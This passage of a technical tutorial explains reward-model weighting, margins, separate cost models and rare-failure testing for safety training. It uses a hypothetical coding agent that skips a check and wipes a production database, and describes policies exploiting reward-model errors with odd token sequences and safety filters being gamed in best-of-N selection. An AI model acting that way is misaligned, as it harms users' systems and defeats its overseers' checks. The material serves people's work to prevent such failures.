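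The scores must be on the right scale before the subtraction. If an overconfident model doubles every gap between scores, the developer should halve the scores first, because subtracting 3.0 would otherwise have only half its intended effect relative to the judges' preferences. Some training methods rescale the scores after the correction. GRPO, for instance, divides the scores of a group of responses to the same prompt by their standard deviation. If 16 responses have a standard deviation of 1 and the correction subtracts 3.0 from an average-scoring one, the standard deviation rises to about 1.24, and dividing by it shrinks the differences among the other 15 scores by about a fifth.

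### Demands on the detector

A label-dependent weight needs danger labels only on the training pairs, so experts can check all 200. The correction needs a danger label for every response the reward model scores, which can be millions during policy training.

The correction doesn't reduce dangerous responses that the detector misses. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers to certain prompts are dangerous and the detector catches nine in ten of them. With w = 20 and β = 0.5, the correction reduces the caught ones from 0.9% to about 0.002% but leaves the missed 0.1% unchanged. Raising w to 1,000 would lower the total by almost nothing more. The policy may even produce more of the missed responses if the reward model scores them highly.

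False alarms are a bigger problem here than in tagging the training data, because dangerous responses can be even rarer among the policy's answers. If one response in 10,000 is dangerous and a detector flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, fewer than 2% of the responses it flags will be dangerous, even if it catches every dangerous one. Every flagged response loses 3.0 points, which teaches the policy to avoid harmless answers that look suspicious.

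A detector that outputs a probability c allows a gentler correction. If the suspect response wrongly ranks first, the expected cost is w with probability c and 1 otherwise, so the developer can subtract

log(1 + c(w − 1))

This assumes that c already includes everything the votes reveal about the danger. The correction is the full log w at c = 1, but only 0.3 at c = 0.018. The detector's probabilities must be calibrated on responses like the ones the policy writes. If the developer balanced the detector's training data to include enough dangerous examples, its probabilities will be inflated, as van den Goorbergh and colleagues describe.

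The detector also has to classify the response, not the topic. If it flags everything about nerve agents, including refusals, the correction subtracts the same amount from the score of every response to the prompt, and the gaps between the scores don't change.

### Choosing weights, correction or both

The choice depends on whether the reward model fails to predict the votes on dangerous comparisons, or predicts them well but the votes don't reflect the harm.

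| Result on held-out dangerous comparisons | What to do |
|---|---|
| Predictions match the votes, and the votes reflect the harm | Neither |
| Predictions match the votes, but a mistake costs more than the votes suggest | Train without label-dependent weights and subtract log w afterwards |
| Predictions are poor, and a trial weight on all dangerous pairs improves them | Keep that weight, whichever response won |
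| Both of these problems | Weight all dangerous pairs in training, then subtract log w |
| Mistakes cost more than the votes suggest, but no detector is reliable enough | Use a label-dependent weight in training |
| Predictions are poor, and no weight helps | Collect more comparisons, fix the labels or add the missing context |

Combining a label-dependent weight with the full correction adjusts for the same cost ratio twice. A weight of 20 already shifts the gap by 3.0, so subtracting 3.0 afterwards brings the total shift to 6.0, as if the cost ratio were 400.

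A developer who inherits a reward model with label-dependent weights shouldn't assume that they shifted the gaps by exactly log w, because their effect may have faded during training. The actual shift can be estimated from fresh votes on pairs of a safe and a dangerous response. With d as the safe response's score minus the dangerous one's, one fits a single constant a in

P(safe response preferred) = σ(d + a)

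The value of a will be about −3.0 if the weight of 20 took full effect and the model is otherwise calibrated, and near zero if the effect faded completely. With 200 votes and 95% agreement, the standard error is about 0.3, small enough to tell these cases apart. The votes must come from pairs outside the training data.

If a label-dependent weight and a later correction are both feasible, the developer can compare them as Autor and colleagues did. The developer trains one reward model with the label-dependent weight and one without, adds log w to the second model's gaps, and compares the two models' weighted losses on held-out dangerous pairs. With only a few hundred pairs, the two may well tie. In that case the correction is more convenient, because the developer can change w from 20 to 50 without retraining the reward model.

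## Telling the model how bad an outcome is

Raising a label-dependent weight from 20 to 50 adds only 0.9 to the ideal reward gap, whether the developer applies the weight in training or afterwards. The rest of the gap comes from the votes, which measure agreement, not harm. At 99% agreement, the votes contribute log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, whether the losing response is a rude reply or a working recipe for a nerve agent.

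### When a rare disaster still pays

The size of the gap matters most when the policy can't tell in advance which responses will end badly. Suppose a coding agent can skip the check of which database it has connected to. Skipping makes its work slightly quicker, and the reward model scores the quicker record 0.1 higher, which corresponds to 52.5% of judges preferring it. Once in 1,000 tasks, the agent wipes a production database, and the reward model scores that record 4.6 below the careful one. Policy training maximises the average reward, and skipping the check changes the average by

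0.999 × 0.1 − 0.001 × 4.6 = +0.095

The policy therefore learns to skip the check. A label-dependent weight of 1,000 would raise the gap to 11.5, and skipping would still gain 0.088. Skipping yields a net gain until the gap reaches about 100.

No set of votes could establish a reward gap of 100, because under the Bradley–Terry model a gap that large means that about one judge in 10^43 would prefer the disaster. Raising the gap from 4.6 to 100 with a label-dependent weight would take a weight of about 10^41.

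Much smaller gaps are enough when the danger is visible in the prompt. If a user asks for a nerve agent recipe, the policy can refuse that request without changing how it answers others. With β = 0.5, a gap of 4.6 divides the odds of giving the recipe by about 10,000.

Judges can also discourage a risky habit by judging the habit instead of its result. Suppose they notice that the agent skipped the check, and 75% of them prefer the careful record even when nothing went wrong. The careful record then scores 1.1 higher on every task, so the agent never gets a higher score by skipping the check. This works only for risks that judges recognise.

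Reward gaps can add up through intermediate responses. If 99% of judges prefer A to B, 99% prefer B to C, and so on, 22 such steps give a total gap of 101. But the number of steps depends on which responses happen to be in the data, so the total still doesn't measure harm.

### Margins

The most direct way to add the missing information is to state a minimum gap. With d as the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, a margin m changes the loss to

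−log σ(d − m)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* gives the margins Meta tried for Llama 2: 3 if annotators called the preferred response significantly better, 2 for better, 1 for slightly better and 0 for negligibly better. If 99% of judges prefer the safe response and all judges use the strongest grade, a margin of 3 raises the ideal gap from 4.6 to about 7.6.

When the model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide gap, a weight of 20 has about the same effect as a margin of 3, because both act like reducing the gap by 3. On pairs that the model ranks incorrectly, their effects are very different.

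| Reward gap d | Size of the derivative, equal weighting | With a margin of 3 | With a weight of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.999 | 19.6 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A margin never raises the derivative above 1, so a single pair can't dominate an update. A margin of 95 is therefore feasible, while a weight of 10^41 isn't. A wrong label with a margin of 95 is still harmful, because its derivative stays close to 1 until the model scores the dangerous response almost 95 points higher than the safe one.

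Very large gaps cause other problems. The network has to produce gaps near 100 on a few pairs and near 1 on the rest, and a 1% error in a gap of 100 is as large as a whole ordinary gap. Policy training can also discard the difference between a bad outcome and a terrible one. GRPO subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, so if 15 of 16 responses score 0, the remaining one ends up at −3.9 whether it scored −10 or −1,000. A developer who relies on large gaps has to leave out that division.

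Llama 2's grades also record how much better one response is than the other overall, so a lively poem can get the same margin over a dull one as a refusal gets over instructions for making a weapon. Basing the margin on harm requires asking annotators a separate question about harm.

Because asking people to grade every pair is expensive, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LEGEND*, computed safety margins from a language model's internal representations. They took harmful requests from AdvBench, which contains 500, and collected a harmful response to each from a model without safeguards and a harmless one from a template such as "I cannot answer that". They used the average difference between the two responses' representations as a direction for safety. For each comparison in a preference data set, they measured how far apart the two responses lay along this direction. They then sorted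 the comparisons into ten bins of equal size and assigned margins from 0.1 to 1.

These margins raised the accuracy of four reward models by an average of 2.05 percentage points on one safety data set and 2.34 on another. Margins computed by averaging the gaps of three separately trained reward models raised it by 1.89 and 2.62 points, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. When Feng and colleagues computed the margins with a 13-billion-parameter language model instead of a 7-billion-parameter one, two of the four reward models did worse than with no margins.

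The reward models also made a new kind of mistake. When picking the best of 32 or 64 responses to a harmful question, they sometimes chose a harmless but irrelevant one.

Equal-sized bins only rank the comparisons, so the top tenth get the largest margin even if nothing in the data is worse than an insult. The safety direction may also partly measure refusal, because the harmless examples were refusals.

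Some automatic margins have nothing to do with harm. In *ChARM*, a reward model for role-playing characters, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) set the margin to

log π(preferred) − log π(rejected)

where π is the probability that the network's own language model gives to the response. This margin follows the model's confidence. It helped with role-play, where the complete method ranked preferences 13% better than the standard loss. For rare dangers it would work backwards. If the model usually repairs databases carelessly, the careful response is the less probable one, so the margin is negative and the loss asks for a smaller gap.

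### Grades, reasons and severity

Developers have also used graded preferences to multiply the loss by 3, 2 or 1. This weights the whole pair, so it has the same limits as any other such weight. Another method turns the grades into soft labels, which train the model as if 95%, 85%, 75% or 65% of judges had chosen the preferred response. The ideal reward gaps are then 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. This is counterproductive for disasters, because even the strongest grade has an ideal gap of only 2.9.

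*Beyond Binary Preferences* treats the grades as an ordered scale and learns where each begins. It places thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < … along the range of possible gaps and models the probability of grade k as

σ(ζ_{k+1} − d) − σ(ζ_k − d)

The top grade, K, has no upper threshold, so the expression reduces to σ(d − ζ_K). This makes the loss on a top-grade comparison a margin loss whose margin comes from the data. For the grades in between, the loss pulls the gap into an interval, penalising gaps that are too large as well as those that are too small.

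No method was consistently best on safety. With Llama 3.1 as the base model and the HelpSteer2 data set, the main ordinal version ranked 89.7% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly, compared with 88.5% for margins and 68.9% for soft labels. With Mistral as the base model, the ordinal version ranked 70.8% correctly, and the weighted loss did best with 82.4%.

The ordinal version of the Llama model also made fewer and smaller mistakes. Across RewardBench it misranked 282 pairs by an average of 0.5 points, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model misranked 433 by an average of 3.8. Part of the difference in size may arise because the ordinal method penalises large thresholds, which can shrink all score gaps, including those on misranked pairs.

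Adding a "catastrophic" grade would not solve the problem of the wiped database. The learned thresholds depend on how consistently annotators use the grades, so they would still measure agreement rather than severity. A developer who wants a gap of 100 has to set it by hand.

Annotators can instead give the reason for their choice. Kazantzidis and colleagues first asked people whether each of two driving clips was safe. If both were safe, they asked which was better and gave that preference a label of 0.75. If only one was safe, it won automatically with a label of 1. If both were unsafe, the label was 0.5. When there were several hazards, they based the label on the most severe one present.

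Comparisons took only slightly longer with the extra questions, at 7.9 seconds each instead of 7.1. After 500 comparisons, the car drove onto the grass significantly less often than with plain preferences. It also slowed down in turns and covered less of the track than with plain preferences that allowed ties.

Corrupting 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips lowered performance only moderately. But when more than about 15% of the answers about comparisons involving an unsafe clip were wrong, the car no longer drove safely or well. Such errors may be uncommon, since a second annotator contradicted the first on about 2% of those comparisons, compared with 23% of the comparisons between safe clips.

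Unsafe clips appeared in 325 of the 600 comparisons that both annotators saw, so this experiment doesn't show how well the method works when such clips are rare. The labels also carry little information about degrees of harm. A label of 1 sets no target for the reward gap, so the gap's final size depends on how long training lasts. In the version with one hazard, the label of 0.5 trains the model to treat two unsafe clips as equally bad, even if one shows a scrape and the other a crash.

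Severity-ordered training tries to teach those degrees. The reward model in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* reads a set of safety rules together with the conversation and outputs the log-odds that the response is safe. To create training data, a language model lists kinds of violation within a category such as violence and sorts them from most to least severe. It then writes guidelines that ban only the worst kind, the two worst kinds and so on. The same conversation should score lower under a strict guideline than under a lenient one, which gives the loss

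−log σ(s_lenient − s_strict − m)

where s is the score and m a margin. The published formula has the two scores in the opposite order, apparently by mistake.

Language models don't always write the guidelines they are asked for, so a filter keeps a pair of guidelines only if, with 95% confidence, the stricter one flags more than 95% of the conversations that the lenient one flags. Adding the pairs that passed raised accuracy on human safety comparisons from the Safe RLHF data set from 66.1% to 76.6%.

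The filter checks how much each guideline bans, but not whether the order of severity is right. If the language model had ranked insults as worse than torture, the pair would still pass, because a guideline that bans both flags everything that a guideline against insults flags. The order of severity therefore depends on the language model's ranking, which doesn't show how much worse torture is than insults.

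Graded scores did reduce over-refusal. With one of the two training methods tested, policies trained on this reward model's scores were more helpful but less safe under all five sets of rules than policies trained on scores from the unmodified Llama model.

### A separate model for harm

Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which fits the reward model only to judgments of helpfulness and fits a separate cost model to judgments of harm (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, 2025). Annotators say which of two responses is more harmful and label each response safe or unsafe.

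The cost model gives a response the cost C. A comparison adds the usual loss, −log σ(C_worse − C_better). The safety labels add

−log σ(−C) for a safe response and −log σ(C) for an unsafe one

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, explain the second part as a comparison with an imaginary response exactly on the border of safety, with a cost of zero. The labels therefore fix the zero point, which ordinary comparisons leave arbitrary.

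Policy training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. It does this by maximising

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

and raising λ whenever the average cost exceeds the limit. The developer no longer has to state a price for harm, because λ adjusts until the policy meets the limit.

But a policy can stay within a limit on average cost and still cause rare disasters. Suppose 99% of judges would call each ordinary response safe and 99% would call a disaster unsafe, so that their costs are −4.6 and +4.6. With a limit of zero, half of all responses could be disasters. One disaster in 1,000 responses gives an average of −4.59, barely above the −4.60 of a policy that never causes one. At that rate, the average would exceed the limit only if each disaster had a cost above about 4,600. The safety labels used to train the cost model record whether a response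 is unsafe, but not how unsafe it is.

Pandit and colleagues raise a different objection, that the cost model can treat safe responses as unsafe. When both responses in a comparison are safe, the loss still pushes up the cost of the slightly worse one. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels. Suppose all five are safe and start with a cost of zero. The worst response loses four comparisons, each of which pushes its cost up with a strength of 0.5, while its safety label pushes it down with the same strength. The first update therefore raises its cost above zero, to the unsafe side.

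How serious this is depends on how often the loss counts each label. If every comparison carries the safety labels of both its responses, as in Li and colleagues' data format, each label counts four times and the two forces balance at the start. The upward push then weakens as the costs spread out, so the worst response moves to the safe side. Even if each label counts only once, all five costs can end up below zero in the right order if training lasts long enough, but a single pass over the data or a penalty on large scores may prevent this.

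Pandit and colleagues also found errors that look like reactions to keywords. Safe RLHF's cost model gave high scores, indicating unsafe content, to advice to call a locksmith and to a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical.

Their own cost model drops the comparisons and learns only from labels of safe or unsafe, with an output between 0 and 1. If its outputs were always exactly 0 or 1, the average cost would be the share of unsafe responses, and the developer could set an acceptable rate directly. A limit of 0.0005 would rule out the habit that wipes one database in 1,000 tasks. For that limit to work, harmless responses would need to score well below 0.0005, but the new model gave the locksmith advice 0.05. The scale also can't represent severity, since minor rudeness and mass murder can both score at most 1. The labelling rule encourages over-refusal as well, because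 it counts any content with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose.

They also replace the adjustable λ with a fixed one that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward, the average cost of the best-scoring policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. With R = 5 and ε = 0.0005, λ would have to be at least 10,000. Their experiments use a moderate λ, and the guarantee covers only the average cost.

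### Why learned costs come out too low

Li and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model makes the averaging problem worse. Harm tends to cascade, as when a robot that has hit one obstacle becomes more likely to hit the next, so most runs do little harm and a few do a great deal. Comparisons show which runs are worse but not by how much, and the harm values that the model learns tend to spread symmetrically around their middle. These values miss the long tail of very bad runs, so their average is too low and the policy appears to meet a limit that it actually breaks.

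Their method, PbCRL, demands more than a positive cost from unsafe runs. It changes the loss for an unsafe label from −log σ(C) to

−log σ(C − δ)

and leaves the loss for safe labels alone. The range from 0 to δ is the dead zone. If a run has a cost of 1 and δ is also 1, the derivative of the loss has a size of 0.50 instead of 0.27, so training pushes the cost up almost twice as hard. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, every unsafe run has a higher cost at every later step than it would under the standard loss. It follows that more runs have costs above any given positive value, which is what they mean by a heavier tail.

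The proof doesn't show that training recovers the true costs. The dead zone applies the same margin to every unsafe run, whether it ends in a scrape or a pile-up. The model still has to learn the difference between them from the comparisons.

PbCRL also has a second loss term that rewards the cost model for spreading its costs out, to give the policy a clearer signal. During policy training, people label small batches of new runs. The method uses these labels to update the cost model and adjusts δ until the share of runs with a positive cost matches the share that people call unsafe.

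Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on simulated robots, where the true costs are known. In three navigation tasks, a robot had to reach a target, push a box or press a button without hitting obstacles. They compared PbCRL with a standard Bradley–Terry cost model in the style of Safe RLHF, and with training on the true costs.

| Task | Cost limit | Trained on true costs | Standard cost model | PbCRL |
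|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

In the Button task, the standard model led to a policy that exceeded the limit by 27%. PbCRL stayed within the limit with a slightly lower return, 8.7 instead of 9.0. In the Push task, its return was lower by more, 3.2 instead of 4.1. PbCRL's learned costs were also closer to the true costs in all three tasks, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions.

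The dead zone and the labelling during policy training both seem to matter for safety. When Li and colleagues left out the labelling, the cost rose to 22.7 in the Goal task and 37.5 in the Push task, both above the limit. Leaving out the term that spreads the costs barely changed the final cost in the Goal task but lowered the return from 23.4 to 20.7.

Its width matters as well. With δ = 0.1, the results barely differed from those of the standard model. A width of 1 worked best. With δ = 2, the learned costs were too high, and the policy became too cautious to do its task well. Another method in the comparison, which learns a cost of either 0 or 1 for each step, was extremely cautious. In the Button task, it brought the cost down to 4.3, but its return was −2.0.

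A developer could also keep the standard cost model and set a lower limit. Li and colleagues tried limits of 18, 15 and 10 in the Goal task. These reduced the true cost but gave a worse trade-off between cost and return than PbCRL. Setting a lower limit also assumes that the developer knows the true limit, which is often implicit in people's labels.

They also ran a small language test, training a one-billion-parameter model on the Safe RLHF data. An AI judge compared the responses of several trained models for harmlessness. PbCRL's win rate was 82.1%, and Safe RLHF's was 76.5%.

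The experiments assume labels without errors, and the robots collided often enough for the data to contain many bad runs. A catastrophe that happens once in 1,000 tasks gives the cost model far fewer examples. A dead zone of 1 also adds only about 1 to the catastrophe's cost, but the example above needed thousands.

### Training the policy on its worst outcomes

Other methods leave the scores alone and change what the policy maximises. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) maximises the average reward of the worst share α of responses to each prompt (the conditional value at risk) and lets the user choose α after training. In the database example with α = 1%, a tenth of those worst responses are disasters. If nothing else affects the score, skipping the check changes their average by 0.1 × (−4.6) + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.37, so a gap of 4.6 is now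 enough to deter it. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's whole distribution of costs with that of the original model and can give extra weight to the highest costs. Both methods depend on correct scores for the worst outcomes. If the reward model scores a wiped database as a good repair, that response never enters the worst 1%, and training concentrates on whatever responses do score lowest. Training also has to encounter the disaster, and at a rate of one in 1,000, only 1.6% of groups of 16 responses contain one.

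### What each method needs and how it fails

| Method | What people have to supply | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the whole pair | Which comparisons are dangerous | Leaves the ideal gap unchanged |
| Label-dependent weight | Also which response is the safe one | Adds only log w to the gap |
| Margin from grades | How much better the preferred response is | Treats a large difference in style like a large difference in harm |
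| Automatic margin | Examples of harmful and harmless responses | May measure refusal or confidence |
| Ordinal labels | A grade for every comparison | Thresholds depend on how consistently people grade |
| Stated reasons | Whether each response is safe, and the hazard | Breaks down when safety labels are wrong |
| Severity-ordered guidelines | Safe or unsafe labels, with a language model's ranking of violations | Gives an order without amounts |
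| Cost model | Harm comparisons and safe or unsafe labels | An average limit hides rare disasters |
| PbCRL | The same labels, plus new ones during policy training | Over-caution if the dead zone is too wide |
| Worst-outcome training | A level of risk | Depends on correct scores for the worst responses |

Weighting requires the least work from annotators, and it is still the right tool when a model underfits dangerous comparisons that it could learn to rank. The other methods don't fix this underfitting by themselves. A cost model fitted to 200 unsafe responses among 100,000 safe ones has the same shortage of unsafe examples as a reward model, and may need frequency weights too.

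Someone has to judge how severe an outcome is, and experts who won't put a number on severity may be willing to say how much risk they would accept. A developer could ask how often they would let an agent wipe a database in exchange for slightly quicker repairs. If they answer one task in a million, and the quicker repairs add 0.1 to the reward on each task, their answer implies a penalty of about 100,000 for wiping a database. People are unreliable with such small probabilities, so the developer should ask the question in several ways and expect a wide range of answers.

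The simplest way to use a figure for how bad an outcome is is to apply it in the correction after training, which can subtract 100 from a dangerous response's score as easily as 3.0. The larger subtraction requires a far more precise detector. If the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses, subtracting 100 from each flagged response lowers the average score of harmless responses by 0.5 points, five times what the agent gained by skipping the check.

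## Testing the weighted model and measuring the price in over-caution

A reward model with heavier weights should rank new dangerous comparisons better, and a policy trained on its scores should do less harm. Neither result is guaranteed, and both can come at the price of refusing harmless requests. A sensible test plan starts with the cheap checks:

1. Before training, set aside test comparisons from scenarios and sources that the training data will not include.
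2. Train reward models with several weights, including a weight of 1, and several random seeds.
3. Score every model separately on each kind of dangerous comparison, on ordinary comparisons, and on harmless requests that look dangerous.
4. Search for dangerous responses that the chosen model scores too highly.
5. Use the model to select responses and to train a policy, and test the results.

### Holding out whole scenarios

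Suppose 400 dangerous comparisons come from 40 scenarios, with ten variations on each. If a developer splits them in half at random, almost every scenario will appear in both halves. The model can then do well on the test half by recognising scenarios from training, so a good score is little evidence of how it would handle a new hazard. Keeping all ten variations of a scenario in the same half avoids this. Holding out a complete source, such as one team's red-team prompts or the records of one deployed agent, also helps.

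Safety results can depend heavily on the source of the test prompts, so relying on one test set can make a model look safer than it is. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, trained a Llama 3 chat model with 60,000 safety examples. It answered safely on 99.3% of prompts from a BeaverTails test set, 95.2% of a selection of real chat requests, and 77.6% of difficult requests from the company's search app.

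With only 200 dangerous comparisons, holding out half for testing would leave just 100 for training. The developer can instead train five models, each without a different fifth of the scenarios, test each on the fifth left out of its training, and pool the results. The developer then trains a final model on all the data. The pooled result evaluates the training method and not the final model, which should do slightly better because it has more data.

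### Reporting results by kind

For each kind of comparison, the report should give the number of test cases, the accuracy, and the calibration with the safe response listed first. A cost-weighted error then combines the kinds:

Σ (frequency in use) × (error rate) × (cost per error)

A report of the total weighted error should also show how much each severity tier contributes, because one test error in a rare tier can change the total substantially. In the tiers used earlier, 10 of every 100,000 comparisons in use concern weapons, and an error on one counts 10,000 times as much as an ordinary error. If the test set has 50 weapons comparisons, a single error among them adds 2,000 to the total per 100,000 comparisons, as much as losing two percentage points of accuracy on all the ordinary comparisons.

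Differences between models are easier to judge by comparing their results on each test pair. Suppose raising the weight from 10 to 50 corrects seven errors on the dangerous test comparisons and introduces two new ones. If the weight made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 18% of the time. Training with several seeds at each weight shows whether the improvement repeats.

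When a developer picks the model with the fewest errors out of many, its measured error rate is also likely to be lower than its true rate. If 15 models, from five weights and three seeds, all have a true error rate of 5%, each will make 10 errors on average in 200 comparisons. But if their errors are independent, the best of them will make only about 5 by chance. The developer should therefore choose the weight on one set of scenarios and report the final result on another.

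### What a small test set can establish

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Comparisons, all ranked correctly | Highest error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

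A single error in 200 comparisons raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1.5% to about 2.35%. Related comparisons raise it too. If the 200 comparisons come from 40 scenarios, and the model always gets either all or none of a scenario's comparisons right, a perfect result only rules out error rates above 7.2%.

An error rate of 1.5% may be far too high. An agent that faces 10,000 such choices a month could make 150 mistakes that the test would not have revealed.

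### Searching for failures

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) explain in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* why random testing is a poor way to find rare disasters. They imagine a self-driving car for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. Showing that the car is worth deploying takes at least 100 million miles of test driving, and nearly 300 million for 95% confidence by the formula above.

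Their own agents had the same problem on a smaller scale. After 300,000 training attempts, one agent that controlled a simulated humanoid body still fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A test of a few thousand attempts would probably have found no falls.

Uesato and colleagues used records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often, to train a network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting position. They then drew many starting positions, ran the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. This took 33 attempts instead of 110,000 for the median humanoid agent, and 5 instead of 1,000 for a simulated racing car.

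A targeted search doesn't measure how often failures occur, but a small change to the method lets it do so. The tester draws starting positions at random, accepts each with probability √f, where f is its predicted risk, and counts any failure from an accepted position as 1/√f failures. Dividing the total by the number of positions drawn, including those rejected, gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. The factor 1/√f is again an importance weight, here correcting for the tester's own selection. A bad predictor makes the estimate noisier but not biased, provided it never assigns zero risk to a position that can fail.

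The search can miss failures that the earlier agents never had, because the predictor has no examples of them. A robust agent might fail only in these new ways.

For a reward model, earlier checkpoints or smaller models can serve as the early-training agent. The developer trains a predictor on the dangerous pairs that these models misrank, uses it to score a large pool of new pairs, and sends the riskiest to experts for fresh labels.

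### Estimating rare failures in language models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most probable token at each step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

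The second figure depends heavily on the judge, another language model. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, and did so at random, 63% of requests would appear to produce harm even if none did. Experts should read a sample of flagged answers before anyone relies on such a number.

To avoid drawing 10,000 answers each time, Angell and colleagues make harmful answers more common. They compute the average difference in the model's internal activations between safe and unsafe examples, and add a multiple of it while the model writes. Each harmful answer from this altered model then counts in proportion to

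(probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered model)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model does so half the time. Then 500 samples from the altered model contain about 250 harmful answers, each with an average weight of 1/5,000. Estimates made this way matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Harmless rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so testing one version of a prompt is not enough.

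In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards unfinished responses that seem to be heading for the rare event. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates tests where failures cluster, and mixes in some ordinary tests to keep the importance weights from becoming too large.

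A developer may also need to predict failures that no test has produced. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to cause the bad behaviour, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest. Their method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the risk of the worst prompt. If the worst of 100 prompts has a risk of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a risk of one in 1,000, the factor is one half. The forecast risk is then 3% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 18% for the worst of 100,000.

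Jones and colleagues used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst risk among up to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that the test prompts resemble those in use, an assumption that fails when attackers adapt or customers give an agent new tools.

### Why the policy needs its own tests

The reward model's test comparisons contain existing responses. Policy training produces new responses and favours those with high scores, including any that score highly by mistake. A reward model can therefore pass every test so far and still lead to a harmful policy.

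To limit this, developers rely on the penalty for moving away from the original model. The average penalty, before it is multiplied by β, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when this penalty provides protection. They treat the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential function, the KL penalty can fail completely.

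Suppose some extreme responses all have a reward of t, and the original model produces one of them with probability 1/t². A new policy that raises this probability to 10/t adds about 10 points to the average reward.

| Reward of the extreme responses | Original probability | New probability | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 | 4.6 |
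| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 4.6 |

The more extreme the reward, the less the policy has to move to gain the same 10 points. If the extreme rewards are errors, the gain doesn't improve true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training produces them. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, a weaker penalty can lead to arbitrarily high true quality, provided quality has no upper limit.

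They then examined two open reward models. One model's scores on responses written by a Llama model looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. A direct search for high-scoring text found only very improbable strings. A policy that produced the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence above 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

Neither result covers a reward model trained with a margin of 95. A large margin can raise the scores of safe responses as well as lower those of dangerous ones, so text that only resembles a refusal might get an extremely high score. Plotting the highest scores in a large sample would reveal this problem, and capping the reward would limit the damage.

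In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a different penalty, the Rényi divergence of order 2. It is the logarithm of the average of π/π₀ over the policy's responses, so it rises sharply when a very rare response becomes much more common. In the table, it stays at 4.6 while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

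The researchers created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but stretches the extremes. With the KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, the stronger model's score usually rose and levelled off. The pattern was similar when a policy learned to exploit a real reward model with odd sequences of tokens, though that reward model scored the responses without their prompts. Both experiments measured quality with another reward model, which may also misjudge some responses.

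### When selection exploits a safety filter

Many systems remove responses that a safety filter rejects and choose the highest-scoring one that remains. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how this can magnify the filter's mistakes. Suppose the filter has excellent average accuracy, but 1% of a model's responses to some prompt are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response. The system picks an unsafe response 63% of the time when it chooses among 100 responses, and 99% when it chooses among 500.

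The test used 714 harmful prompts, with 256 responses to each from a Qwen model. Llama Guard served as the filter, and a separate classifier determined which responses were actually unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, the share of selected responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% when the system drew one response to 13.4% when it drew 256. With the Skywork reward model, the share fell to 6.8%.

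Both reward models were tested with the same responses and the same filter. With 256 responses, the system had no safe response left to choose in 1.6% of cases with either model. In a further 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, a safe response was available but an unsafe one scored higher. The reward model therefore has to correctly rank the responses that the filter gets wrong, and few test sets contain such responses. The correction after training has the same weakness when its detector misses a dangerous response.

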